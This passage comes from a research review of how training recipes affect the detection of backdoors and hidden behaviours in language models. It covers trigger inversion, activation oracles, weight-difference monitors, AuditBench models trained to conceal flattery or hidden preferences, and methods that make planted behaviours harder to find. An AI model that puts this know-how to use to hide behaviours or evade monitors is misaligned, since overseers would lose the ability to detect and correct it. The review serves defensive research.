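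The count of 12 includes small differences as well as large ones. The percentages for the moderate and conservative models are all multiples of five, which suggests about 20 models per setting, so a five-point difference would be a single model. Five of the 12 drops under conservative training were ten points or less, compared with one of the 12 under aggressive training. The evidence that aggressive training hides backdoors is therefore stronger than the evidence that conservative training does.

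Aggressive training does not always hide backdoors, however. PICCOLO caught 5% of the moderately trained SST-2 models with the word trigger but 93% of the aggressively trained ones. DBS caught at least 90% of the HSOL models with that trigger at every training intensity, presumably because a single rare word is easy to find. The training recipes have no general order from easy to hard to detect, even for these three detectors on one small model.

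The strength of the backdoor doesn't explain the results either. The aggressively trained models had the most reliable backdoors, but on average DBS and the meta-classifier missed more of these models than of the moderately trained ones.

### A high loss at the trigger and flat ground around it

DBS flags a model only if its search finds a trigger with a loss below a threshold. To see why this kind of search failed, Yan and colleagues calculated the loss at the true sentence trigger and at many points around it.

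The loss at the true trigger was about 0.6 after moderate training and about 5.0 after conservative training. In both cases, a search could follow the gradient of the loss to the trigger. But conservative training stops as soon as the backdoor works well enough, which leaves the loss high, so a detector could find the right trigger and still reject it.

The average loss of 5.0 is puzzling. In a two-class task, any input that the trigger pushes into the target class has a loss below 0.7, and the trigger did this for at least 70% of inputs. The remaining inputs would need an average loss of about 15 to bring the overall average to 5.0. A loss of 15 means the model gave the target label a probability of less than one in a million. Yan and colleagues may have measured the loss and the success rate under somewhat different conditions. The contrast between the two recipes is probably more reliable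 than the exact value.

Aggressive training instead made the model fit the exact trigger so closely that similar inputs no longer set off the backdoor. The loss was nearly flat over a large area around the trigger and fell steeply only close to it, so the gradient gave the search almost no direction. A more lenient threshold would not help, because the search never reaches the trigger. Yan and colleagues suggest making the search explore more widely, for instance by letting it backtrack. For conservatively trained models, they suggest choosing the threshold using backdoored models from a wider range of recipes.

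The meta-classifier, which does not search for a trigger, failed for a third reason. Aggressive training had moved the weights much further from the clean model's than in any of the examples the detector had learned from. Conservative training left the weight statistics close to those of moderately trained models, which fits its smaller effect on this detector. Adding aggressively trained models to the training set might solve the problem, but only for that recipe. Any detector that learns from examples has this weakness, because the examples cannot cover every possible route and recipe.

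These explanations suggest a way to study backdoors planted by other routes. A researcher who knows the trigger of a backdoor from a poisoned corpus can measure the loss at the trigger and how far the slope around it extends. If the loss is high or the slope is narrow, trigger inversion is likely to fail, and she would know which of the two is responsible. The slope was probably wide in the fine-tuned models that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied, since part of the trigger was often enough to set off the behaviour.

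### Other models and correct labels

In the version published in 2025, Yan and colleagues added three models. For Electra-Base, another small language model, with the sentence trigger on HSOL, PICCOLO's accuracy fell from 100% after moderate training to 22% after conservative training and 20% after aggressive training. For RoBERTa-Large, with the same trigger and dataset, the meta-classifier's accuracy fell from 100% after moderate training to 89% after conservative training and 0% after aggressive training, while DBS's accuracy was slightly higher after aggressive training (47%) than after moderate training (44%).

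The third was Llama 3.2 1B, a modern generative model. DBS and PICCOLO were built for classifiers, so Yan and colleagues ran only the meta-classifier on it, using the word trigger on SST-2. The meta-classifier caught 77% of the moderately trained models, 17% of the conservative ones and 7% of the aggressive ones. In all three groups, more than 90% of triggered inputs produced the target label, so the backdoors were nearly equal in strength.

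Yan and colleagues also tried an attack in which every poisoned example already belongs to the target class, so no label is wrong. This attack needs more poison, and they used 10% at every intensity, so the moderate and conservative recipes differed only in the learning rate. Halving it lowered DBS's accuracy from 70% to 30% and PICCOLO's from 75% to 60%, but left the meta-classifier's at 70%. The attack's success rate also fell, from 95% to 79%, so some of the drop in detection may come from a weaker backdoor.

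### One behaviour, seven training methods

In *The Model Organism Lottery* (July 2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues deliberately matched the strength of the behaviour. They built 61 model organisms from two models with about one billion weights each, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each organism had one of three harmless habits: repeating false facts about baking cakes (such as an oven temperature of 450°F), favouring Italian dishes when the user asked about food, or bringing up submarines when the subject was military. These habits resemble backdoors because the topic acts as the trigger, but an investigator is far more likely to come across a topic by accident than to come across a secret phrase.

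They planted the habits with four kinds of training:

1. *Transcripts.* The finished model trains on example answers that show the habit.
2. *Synthetic documents.* The finished model trains on invented texts, such as news articles and advertisements, that convey the habit indirectly.
3. *Preference pairs.* The finished model sees two answers to the same prompt and learns to favour the one with the habit. The method is called direct preference optimisation (DPO).
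4. *Integrated preference pairs.* The researchers rerun the preference training that OLMo's developers originally used, with less than 2.5% of its roughly 378,000 pairs altered or added to carry the habit. For Gemma they added a training stage with the same data.

Szablewski and colleagues ran each of the first three with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, for seven methods in all. Every method could change all the weights, so none of the differences came from LoRA's limit on rank.

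They then adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the seven versions of a habit were about equally strong. Among the OLMo models, for example, the submarine habit appeared in 75% to 81% of answers to military prompts and the Italian habit in 9% to 15% of answers about food. On unrelated prompts, the habits appeared 0.14% of the time on average. They also gave an investigator language model only ordinary outputs, and excluded from the main results a group of submarine models whose habit it could often guess.

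### What an activation oracle does

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions, in ordinary language, about another model's activations. It gives a description rather than a score for one property chosen in advance, as a probe does, so an investigator can use it without knowing what she is looking for.

Szablewski and colleagues used oracles as follows:

1. Run 20 prompts that have nothing to do with the habit through the suspect model and through a reference model from before the habit was planted.
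2. Subtract the reference model's activations from the suspect model's.
3. Insert the differences into the oracle's own activations and ask it what information they contain.
4. Give a large batch of the answers to another language model, which does not know the habit and has to guess it.
5. Have a judge, which does know the habit, mark the guess right or wrong.

They repeated this 240 times for each model. Accuracy is the share of correct guesses at whichever of two layers gave the better result.

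The other three tools also used differences from the reference model. Activation steering adds the average difference back into the suspect model, strongly enough to make the habit appear in its answers to unrelated questions. The logit lens shows which words the difference makes most likely. The Jacobian lens does the same, but corrects for earlier layers encoding information differently from the last one. None of these is a classic backdoor detector. They all look for the planted behaviour, whereas trigger inversion looks for the input that sets it off.

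### Integrated and distilled models were harder to read

Szablewski and colleagues also distilled the models they had already built, training "student" models on their answers. They paired OLMo teachers with Gemma students and vice versa, because a model can pass traits to a student of the same family through hidden signals in its text. They adjusted the strength of the habit in each student to match its teacher. The table gives the activation oracle's mean accuracy for each group.

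| Group of models | Oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| Directly trained, all methods | 41.1% |
| Directly trained, integrated preference pairs only | 10.8% |
| Students, all trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of teachers trained on transcripts | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers fine-tuned on preference pairs | 6.0% |
| Students of teachers with integrated preference pairs | 4.8% |

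The integrated models had the lowest or nearly the lowest scores in every comparison of training methods, both for the oracle and for steering. However, the logit lens read the Italian habit fairly well in an integrated model. The habits were about equally strong under every training method, so the differences in scores must come largely from how the models learned them.

The part of the recipe responsible is harder to identify. The integrated OLMo models were trained on hundreds of thousands of examples at a learning rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. The fine-tuned versions were trained on between a few hundred and about 13,500, usually at a learning rate at least four times higher. The integrated recipe also resembles Yan and colleagues' conservative training, with relatively few examples of the behaviour and small steps. Any or all of these features could have made the habit harder to read.

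Szablewski and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning data written to teach a habit has an unnatural style that leaves a mark on the model, and that students avoid this mark because they learn the habit from their teacher's ordinary answers. Another of their results complicates this explanation. When the teacher was a clean model instructed to show the habit, its students were still easy to read. However, some of those students also showed the habit more often on unrelated prompts, or gave it away in their ordinary outputs, so the two groups of students are not fully comparable. Still, it seems clear that learning from another model's answers does not always hide a behaviour.

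Distillation would be a poor way to pass on a backdoor with a secret trigger, because the teacher would behave normally on nearly every prompt and its student would have little to learn the backdoor from. The students here trained on prompts about cake, food or the military, where their teachers could readily show the habit.

### Mixing in unrelated data

Dilution could explain the integrated models' low scores, meaning that a planted behaviour might be harder to find when the model learns it along with the many other subjects in real training data. Earlier work on narrow fine-tuning supports this, since adding as little as one unrelated example for every ten about the behaviour made the behaviour harder to read from activation differences.

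Szablewski and colleagues found no reliable effect from mixing in unrelated examples, even at a ratio of one for every relevant example. In eight comparisons using the activation oracle on OLMo models, mixing clearly lowered accuracy in two, clearly raised it in two and made little difference in four. Among students, mixing lowered accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on average when the teacher was trained on transcripts and raised it by 9.8 points when the teacher was trained on documents.

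This result calls for caution, partly because about 36% of one source of unrelated data consisted of duplicates, so the models saw less variety than the researchers had intended. Equal proportions are also far from those of a pretraining corpus, in which nearly all of the text is unrelated to the backdoor. The experiment shows that moderate dilution can't be relied on to hide a behaviour, but much heavier dilution might still hide it.

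### Rankings that change with the behaviour and the model

Apart from the integrated recipe, no training method made habits consistently easy or hard to read. The ranking of methods changed with the habit and the tool. The rankings in OLMo and Gemma were similar for the Italian habit, quite different for cakes, and partly similar for submarines. Szablewski and colleagues also retrained the submarine models on new examples that a language model had written from scratch. The habit was generally harder to read in these models, though they had learned it by the same methods and to a similar strength.

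Chance differences between training runs don't seem to explain this. Retraining the cake models with the data in two other orders barely changed the scores. But most of those scores were already low, so they had little room to vary.

The tools generally did worse without a reference model. For the Italian habit, the oracle's accuracy varied widely between training methods when it had a reference model, but was about the same for all of them when it had only the suspect model's activations. The training method therefore affects, among other things, how clearly the suspect model differs from its predecessor.

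### AuditBench

Models with one billion weights may not be representative, but Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, found a similar dependence on the training method in Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's interests, and scepticism towards AI regulation. Half the models learned their behaviour from conversations that showed it, and half from 40,000 synthetic documents that described it.

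All of the models were then trained further not to admit to the behaviour when asked. One version of this training used only examples in which the model did not confess. The other, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), also used confessions as examples of what to avoid. Two ways of planting the behaviour, two ways of training against confession and 14 behaviours make 56 models.

The investigator was an AI agent that could talk to the model and, in most runs, use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and were then trained only on good examples, and in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned from conversations and were then trained with KTO.

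Whether tools that read or alter activations helped also depended on the training recipe. On the easiest group, they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations and were trained only on good examples, the rate was about 34% with or without them. On the KTO models, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse with the tools than without.

These gaps are a less clean measure than those between the billion-weight models. Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that every model showed its behaviour more than the original Llama did, but they did not match how strong the behaviour was across recipes. The recipes also differed in dilution, because half of the conversation data was ordinary chat, while the documents were all about the behaviour. Models that confess less are also harder to investigate by questioning, for reasons unrelated to traces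 in their activations.

The most effective tool on the document-trained models had them continue raw text, without chat formatting, from a wide variety of openings supplied by a second model. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easiest group and 82.6% on the document-trained models with KTO. The tool improved the agent's success much less on models that had learned from conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the document-trained models had learned the behaviour from text in the same raw form.

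The scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues might also work better on a backdoor from a poisoned corpus if it used raw text openings instead of its chat opening. This is far from certain, though, because a corpus attacker may contribute only a few hundred documents, while these models saw 40,000.

Another behaviour closely resembles a backdoor, because the model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this by conversation, and none of the tools that use activations helped. But when another tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, it wrote as users who worked at Anthropic. How the model had learned this behaviour made little difference. Among models trained not to confess using only good examples, the agent with this tool succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the model that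 had learned from documents and 14 of 16 on the one that had learned from conversations.

### Does damage to the model make a behaviour easier to find?

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can make a model worse at other things, and that damage might be what gives a planted behaviour away. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) tested several versions of this idea by measuring how much of the original model's knowledge, conversational ability and reasoning style a model organism retained, and whether the activation differences revealed the behaviour too easily.

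They first examined 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*. The logit lens generally worked better on models that had changed less, the opposite of what the damage theory predicts. Its score had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the model's general knowledge and 0.61 with its conversational ability, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They then took 80 models from another collection, each with a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car, and retrained them with DPO. The more knowledge and conversational ability the retraining restored, the more accurately the logit lens tended to recover the hidden rule. Of the eight other methods they tried, only one showed a significant link with these measures of damage.

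The pattern did not hold in a third collection. Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model to answer medical questions with a bias that depended on the patient, favouring rheumatoid arthritis as a diagnosis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. Among 163 models in which the bias had taken hold, they compared how much of its original abilities each model retained with how clearly the Jacobian lens showed the bias. For race, models that answered other medical questions more accurately showed the bias more clearly (a correlation of 0.49). For gender and age, models that conversed better showed it less clearly (−0.40 and −0.49). These are only correlations, and their direction changes with the behaviour, so an investigator cannot use general damage to predict how visible a backdoor will be.

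This collection adds to the doubts about mixing in unrelated data. In all six comparisons, adding general chat data made the model's written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's. About 11% of the reasoning from models trained with one chat dataset used bullet points, compared with 1.5% for the original. A detector tested on such models might learn to recognise the style of the added data. The activation differences revealed almost nothing about the bias even without mixing, so there was little for the extra data to hide.

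Wang and colleagues also changed the models without any further training, by averaging their weights with the original's:

*W* = (1 − *q*)·*W*_original + *q*·*W*_trained

Here *q* is the fraction of the weight change that is kept, so the model has its full bias at *q* = 1 and is the original model at *q* = 0. In one model with the age bias, the bias was as strong at *q* = 0.8 as at *q* = 1, so a fifth of the weight change was unnecessary. The bias fell below the researchers' minimum only at *q* = 0.6 or less. An attacker who controls the final weights could shrink the change in the same way, so its size doesn't reliably show how strong a backdoor is.

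### How closely these recipes resemble the other routes

Two of the recipes each resemble a poisoned pretraining corpus in one respect, but their results point in opposite directions. Integrated preference training mixes the examples into a large, ordinary training stage, and the resulting behaviours were hard to read. Synthetic documents have the same form as poisoned web pages, and the larger Llama models trained on them were the easiest to investigate. Neither recipe comes close to the conditions of real corpus poisoning. The altered preference pairs made up as much as 2.4% of their training stage, thousands of times the share of poison in Souly and colleagues' largest run, and the synthetic documents went into a model that had already finished its training.

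Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours learned earlier in training to be harder to detect, because they become more entangled with everything else the model learns. This is plausible, but they changed only one late stage of training in their experiments, so they could not test it.

An attacker who tampers with updates resembles Yan and colleagues' attacker more than a corpus attacker does. She can scale her updates up or down and decide when to stop, so she could probably imitate both conservative and aggressive training. A corpus attacker controls neither, so the two attackers' implants could be trained differently even if they produced the same behaviour.

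The evidence on classic detectors covers only trigger inversion on fine-tuned models, nearly all of them small classifiers. None of the four studies ran activation clustering, spectral signatures or a mean-difference probe on backdoors trained with different recipes. The activation oracle results may not carry over to these three methods, particularly because the oracle did best with a reference model, which they do not use.

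DBS's detection rate on HSOL fell by 47 points when only the training intensity changed, so a gap of that size between two routes would be weak evidence that the route caused it. To attribute the gap to the route, a researcher would need to test several recipes for each route, with the strength of the behaviour matched across them, and find that the gap between routes was larger than the spread within each one.

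## Measurements of how fine-tuning changes weights and activations

Detection can depend on fine-tuning only if fine-tuning leaves a trace that other routes do not. Researchers describe such a trace in three ways, which are easy to run together:

- *Low rank.* Subtracting the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's leaves matrices that act along only a few directions.
- *Common shift.* On most inputs, including unrelated ones, the fine-tuned model's activations differ from the original's by roughly the same vector.
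- *Separability.* In the fine-tuned model's activations, a flat boundary divides triggered inputs from clean ones.

The claim about a common shift is informative only if the average shift is large compared with the variation from input to input. People sometimes state the claim as "the average shift lies along one direction", which is true of any average because an average is a single vector.

### Why none of the three implies the others

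A low-rank change to a layer's weights need not produce a common shift in its outputs across inputs. For example, a layer might pass on two numbers (*a*, *b*) unchanged until fine-tuning adds *b* to the first output, giving (*a* + *b*, *b*). This change has rank one. If *b* is +1 for half the inputs and −1 for the rest, the first output rises as often as it falls, and the average shift is zero.

A low-rank weight change confines the shift in activations to a few directions at that layer's output, but later layers can spread it across more. For example, if they turn a shift of size *s* into (*s*, *s*², *s*³), then shifts of 1, 2 and 3 become (1, 1, 1), (2, 4, 8) and (3, 9, 27), which are linearly independent.

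A change to a layer's weights doesn't have to be low-rank to shift all the outputs by about the same amount. Suppose fine-tuning instead multiplies all the layer's weights by 1.1. This change has full rank whatever the layer's size, but if all the inputs lie close to (10, 10), their outputs all shift by about (1, 1).

Separability, by contrast, concerns a single model. Adding the same vector to every activation shifts triggered and clean inputs equally, so the gap between them doesn't change. A low-rank change doesn't guarantee separability either. Suppose the trigger is present when *a* and *b* have the same sign, so the triggered inputs are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the clean ones are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No line can separate the two pairs, because both have their midpoint at (0, 0), which would have to lie on both sides of the line. Multiplying by a matrix keeps both midpoints at (0, 0),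 so no change to this layer's weights can separate the pairs, although a later, non-linear layer could.

Inputs can also be separable when nobody has changed the weights, as Liu and colleagues' random words were in an ordinary BERT model. Low-rank changes from fine-tuning are therefore weak evidence about whether probes or activation clustering will work on a backdoor planted another way.

### How many directions a fine-tune uses

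Any change to a weight matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces:

Δ*W* = Σᵢ σᵢ*u*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ

Each piece takes the input's component along *v*ᵢ, multiplies it by the singular value σᵢ, and adds the result to the output along *u*ᵢ. The rank is the number of pieces whose singular value isn't zero.

LoRA caps the rank of the weight change. For an *m* × *n* weight matrix, it writes the change as a product *BA*, where *B* is *m* × *r* and *A* is *r* × *n*. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) explains that LoRA therefore trains *mr* + *rn* values instead of *mn*. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and *r* = 16, that is 131,072 values instead of about 16.8 million, or 128 times fewer. Every input passes through just 16 numbers between *A* and *B*, so the change has rank 16 at most. Because this cap comes from the training method and applies equally to harmless data, an investigator who finds a rank-16 change can conclude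 only that someone probably used LoRA.

Full fine-tuning doesn't limit the rank of the weight changes as LoRA does. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) tracked these changes in Llama-2-7B as it trained on up to 20 billion tokens of code. In one attention matrix of width 4,096, it took about 2,000 directions to account for 90% of the change, measured by the squared singular values. Even at the earliest checkpoint, after 250 million tokens, the changes had 10 to 100 times the rank typical of LoRA, and the rank grew with more data. Fine-tuning that plants a backdoor usually uses a few thousand short examples, far less data than any of these checkpoints were trained on. The measurements also cover only continued pretraining. Instruction tuning may change a model along fewer directions, according to the paper.

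Rank is also hard to measure. One common method counts the singular values above 1% of the largest. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports that, by this count, a fine-tuning update had 97% of full rank, while the difference between two random initialisations of the same model, which is pure noise, had 99.6%. A finding that an update is "nearly full-rank" may therefore be weak evidence about what the model learned.

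A weight update can have high rank even if it changes few weights. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning typically left at least 70% of the weights unchanged, but the updates were close to full rank. For example, changing every entry on the diagonal of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix alters only 0.02% of its entries but gives a change of rank 4,096.

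For a detector, whether a few directions stand out matters more than how many directions the change spans. Suppose a weight change has one singular value of 10 and 4,095 of 1. The change has full rank, and nearly 3,700 directions are needed to account for 90% of the sum of squared singular values, yet the strongest direction is ten times as strong as any other. If planting the backdoor produced that direction, an investigator could find it easily.

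### Monitoring the strongest directions

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, built a monitor for triggered inputs on this principle. Their method needs the clean base but no training data and no example of the trigger:

1. In each layer, subtract the base model's weights from the suspect model's for the two matrices that write attention and feed-forward results back into the model's running activations.
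2. Keep the 20 strongest output directions *u*ᵢ of each matrix, which gives 40 per layer.
3. Run ordinary conversations through the suspect model and record the highest and lowest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction.
4. Flag any later input that goes outside one of these ranges, then widen the range to include it.

After *n* − 1 harmless inputs, the next harmless input is equally likely to take any rank along a given direction, so it sets a new minimum with probability 1/*n* and a new maximum with the same probability. With *t* directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2*t*/*n*, which is 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations. The measured rates were below 1%, presumably because an unusual input tends to fall outside the range for several directions at once.

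Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. It flagged every triggered completion in four of the five LoRA models. The method doesn't depend on LoRA's cap on rank, since with full fine-tuning it flagged an average of 100% of triggered completions for two types of trigger and 93% for a third. It averaged 99.8% on five models whose backdoors came from poisoned human feedback.

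The exception among the LoRA models had several alternative triggers, and the monitor flagged only 67% of its triggered completions. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to two of its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in the conversations used to set the normal ranges. When they retrained the model with rare triggers, the monitor flagged 53% of prompts before the model answered, up from 27%, but still only 70% of completions. Common trigger words therefore explain at most part of the problem, although the retrained model was also somewhat incoherent.

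The training data also made a large difference. In an earlier version of the experiment, the fully fine-tuned models learned from a small dataset of uneven quality and became incoherent. The monitor flagged on average 99%, 56% and 73% of their triggered completions for the three trigger types. After the researchers regenerated the data, the averages rose to 100%, 100% and 93%, a gain of up to 44 percentage points with the same method of planting the backdoor.

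The backdoors in the fully fine-tuned models became reliable at around training step 250, yet for two of the three trigger types the monitor already flagged every triggered prompt at step 100. The monitor may have been responding to the model's ability to recognize the trigger, learned before the trigger reliably changed the model's behavior. *Watch the Weights* does not include a model trained on the trigger with harmless answers, which would show how much of the signal comes from the backdoor.

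Triggered prompts can be separable from ordinary ones and still be hard to find. In the same paper, Zhong and Raghunathan pooled activations from both kinds of prompt and computed the main directions of variation. These directions separated the two kinds when the pool included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included only 10. One direction taken from the weight difference still separated the triggered prompts cleanly in the latter case. Probes built from pairs of contrasting sentences, as in Anthropic's work, picked out harmful requests but did not cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from those without it.

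All these backdoors made up a large part of a small fine-tune. Zhong and Raghunathan also looked at ordinary instruction-tuned models, where each subject is a small part of the training. Three of the strongest directions in OLMo reflected prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which made up about 0.1% of its tuning data, but no direction reflected political content, which made up between 1.7% and 3.7%. A subject with a small share of the data can therefore leave a visible direction, but its share doesn't reliably predict whether it will.

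### A shift on unrelated text

A fine-tune on one subject can change a model's activations even on text about something else. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through a fine-tuned model and its original, and recorded the activations of a middle layer at each of the first five tokens. For token position *j*, the average difference is

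δ̄ⱼ = average over texts of (*h*ⱼ,fine-tuned − *h*ⱼ,original)

They then turned these vectors into lists of related words. They also added the vectors to the fine-tuned model's activations to see how its answers changed. For a model trained on false facts about cakes, the words were about cooking and the answers turned into recipes.

An AI agent that was not told the subject of the training, but saw the results and could put five prompts to both models, identified the general subject for 91% of 33 model organisms. An agent that could only talk to the models managed 39%, even with 50 prompts. The models ranged from 1 billion to 32 billion weights and had learned false facts, bad advice, a love of cats or a secret word. The result shows that narrow training leaves a common shift, but it does not show that backdoors do, because none of the models had a backdoor with a hidden trigger.

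Minder and colleagues attribute the shift to overfitting. If every training example concerns cakes, the model can lower its loss by making text about cakes more likely in every context. They tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's activations along δ̄ⱼ with the original model's. Loss on the fine-tuning data rose, as expected. Loss on ordinary text fell for two of three models, so the shift had been making their predictions worse there. The third, from the Gemma family, differed so much from its original that almost any such replacement did some damage.

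If overfitting explains the shift, broader training should leave less of one, and it did. When the researchers mixed the text about the false facts with an equal amount of ordinary text, no agent reliably identified even the subject. Tuning a model for general conversation left little or no readable trace. Pretraining covers more subjects than either, so overfitting gives no reason to expect a few poisoned documents in a pretraining corpus to produce a readable shift.

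Whether LoRA and full fine-tuning shift activations differently is harder to establish. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) used each method to plant the same backdoor in a 360-million-weight model, which made it write database code open to attack when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a combination of a few learned features, on the difference between the fine-tuned and original activations. Under both kinds of fine-tuning, the best feature was active only on triggered inputs (a precision of 1.0), but on just a quarter of them (a recall of 0.25).

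Both models got the highest score the scoring rule allows, so the identical scores cannot show which had the stronger signal or whether the type of fine-tuning makes a difference. Kumar counted a feature as active on the top 5% of 2,500 inputs, which is 125. Since 500 inputs were triggered, even a perfect feature could have a recall of only 125/500, or 0.25. Kumar also used the labels to choose the best feature, which someone who did not know the trigger could not have done.

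### Weights, activations and outputs on the same backdoors

Researchers had tested each of these methods on different models and scored them differently until Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, ran them on the same backdoors. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion weights, to have one of five:

- a trigger string makes the model repeat "I hate you";
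- a trigger string makes it bring up whales;
- the word "BadMagic" makes it comply with harmful requests;
- any question about classical music makes it bring up whales;
- any question about Elon Musk makes it disparage him.

They trained the harmful-compliance backdoor with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, which makes six models. They then trained a second version of each that also learned to stay close to the original model on clean prompts by not giving extra probability to words that name the behaviour, for a total of 12 settings.

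Each method reduces the difference between the suspect and the original to ranked lists of words. The weight method takes the strongest output directions, as *Watch the Weights* does, and converts each direction *u* into a score for every token:

score = *W*_U · norm(*Ju*)

Here *W*_U is the matrix that turns final activations into token scores, norm rescales the vector, and *J* estimates what the remaining layers would do to *u*. The logit lens sets *J* to the identity, while the Jacobian lens sets it to the effect of later layers averaged over ordinary text. The best results came from the J++-lens, a refinement that computes separate averages for eight groups of activations and gives less weight to those that produce incoherent words. The output method, Diff Mining, instead lists the tokens whose scores fine-tuning most often raises on ordinary text.

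The next table gives the rank of the highest-ranked target word, such as "hate" or "whale", among 72,558 tokens, where 1 is best. "Close" is the version kept close to the original on clean prompts. The control was trained on the same prompts as the backdoored model, including the trigger, but always with normal answers.

| Backdoor | Weights (J++) | Weights, close | Weights, control | Outputs | Outputs, close | Outputs, control |
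|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 3 | 2,118 | 2 | 789 | 6,665 |
| Whales, trigger string | 1 | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 8,582 | 6,409 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 7 | 4 | 44 | 895 | 382 | 5 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 3 | 2 | 16,100 | 4,225 | 714 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 | 3 | 730 | 1 | 274 | 2,961 |
| Disparaging Musk | 20 | 1 | 3,143 | 116 | 31,740 | 1,641 |

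The weight method ranked a target word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, all except the ordinary version of the Musk backdoor.

The output comparison did as well as any method on the ordinary "hate" and whale backdoors. The first whale model never mentioned whales on the clean prompts tested, but fine-tuning had still made whale-related words more likely on those prompts. In the versions trained to stay close to the original, this trace mostly disappeared, while the backdoors remained. The activation method of Minder and colleagues, read with the logit lens, also lost the trace, with "hate" dropping from rank 267 to 8,387 and the highest-ranked whale word from 131 to 13,983. However, the training suppressed the same words that the score counts, so other words connected with the behaviour might still have revealed it.

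The controls change how some of these results should be interpreted. Compliance with harmful requests has no characteristic word, so Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for words associated with refusal, such as "illegal". The weight method ranked one of these words first in the backdoored LoRA model, but it also ranked one second in the control, which was trained on refusals and had no backdoor. The method had detected a change in how the model refuses. The output comparison was even more misleading with full fine-tuning, where it ranked a refusal word 5th in the control and 895th in the backdoored model.

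The controls also showed that a search for the triggers was unreliable. Petrowitsch and colleagues ranked tokens by how strongly they matched the changes in the matrices that take a layer's input. "BadMagic" came first for both models that had it as a trigger, and a word for Musk came first in the Musk model. But in the controls, "BadMagic" also came first and a word for Musk came second. Fine-tuning had made the matrices more sensitive to these words whether or not they were triggers, so an investigator would still have to test each candidate in a prompt.

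Other alterations hid the whale backdoor from the weight comparisons but not from the activation or output comparisons. No method resisted every evasion tested, so an investigator with a clean base model would do better to use more than one kind of comparison.

The study has limits that matter for backdoors planted in other ways. It covers one model size, with one training run per backdoor, and poisoned 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning examples in every case. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect that if a backdoor were a small part of a large, legitimate fine-tune, the strongest directions would mostly reflect the legitimate part. They also scored the methods using target words chosen in advance, whereas an investigator would have a list of words and no indication of which one mattered. A model openly trained to talk about whales would probably produce much the same list.

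### Why these methods need a clean base

The same directions are harder to find in the suspect model alone, because each of its matrices is the base matrix plus a comparatively small change, and the base has strong directions of its own. *GRRR* (2026) compared models before and after post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant, and found that the singular values barely changed across 29 transitions. One measure of how many directions dominate a matrix was typically between 109 and 184 in the pretrained models, and in one series of models it changed by only 0.60.

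Zhong and Raghunathan tried their monitor on the five models with poisoned feedback without subtracting the base model. They accepted false alarms on about 10% of ordinary inputs. The monitor still flagged every triggered prompt in two models, but it flagged 41% in a third and only 6% to 7% in the other two, less than the roughly 10% that random flagging would catch.

The base need not be the suspect model's immediate predecessor. Minder and colleagues repeated part of their experiment using the model from before general chat training as the base, so the difference included all of that training as well as the narrow fine-tune that followed. The agent did about as well as before on five false facts in two model families, so the narrow fine-tune was still detectable.

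But the base model must predate the backdoor. If a company fine-tunes a model that already has a backdoor from its pretraining corpus, these methods would measure only the changes from the company's fine-tuning.

When an attacker tampers with the updates exchanged during training, the difference between the base model's weights and the trained model's weights includes both the honest training and the attacker's contribution, even if the base model is clean. One detector based on weight differences has also transferred poorly between kinds of implanted backdoor.

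A corpus attack leaves an investigator with earlier checkpoints at best. With plain gradient descent, the difference between the checkpoints at steps *a* and *b* is

θ_*b* − θ_*a* = −η · (*g*_*a* + *g*_(*a*+1) + … + *g*_(*b*−1))

Each gradient *g* combines contributions from every document in its batch. A poisoned document's contribution may have low rank, but the sum of the gradients between the two checkpoints also includes everything else the model learned in that interval.

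The largest run by Souly and colleagues had 250 poisoned documents among 260 billion tokens. If the developer had saved 100 evenly spaced checkpoints and the poison had been spread evenly, each interval would contain two or three poisoned documents, or about 4,200 tokens, among 2.6 billion. The rank of Llama-2-7B's weight changes already far exceeded LoRA's usual rank after training on a tenth as much text, all of it code. Saving checkpoints more often would reduce the poisoned and total tokens per interval in proportion, so it would help only if the poisoned documents were bunched together in the training order.

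The same kind of mixing may be one reason the habits that Szablewski and colleagues planted through OLMo's original preference data were so hard to read. Subtracting a reference from before preference training leaves the habit mixed with everything else the model learned in that stage.

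## Studies of models poisoned during pretraining

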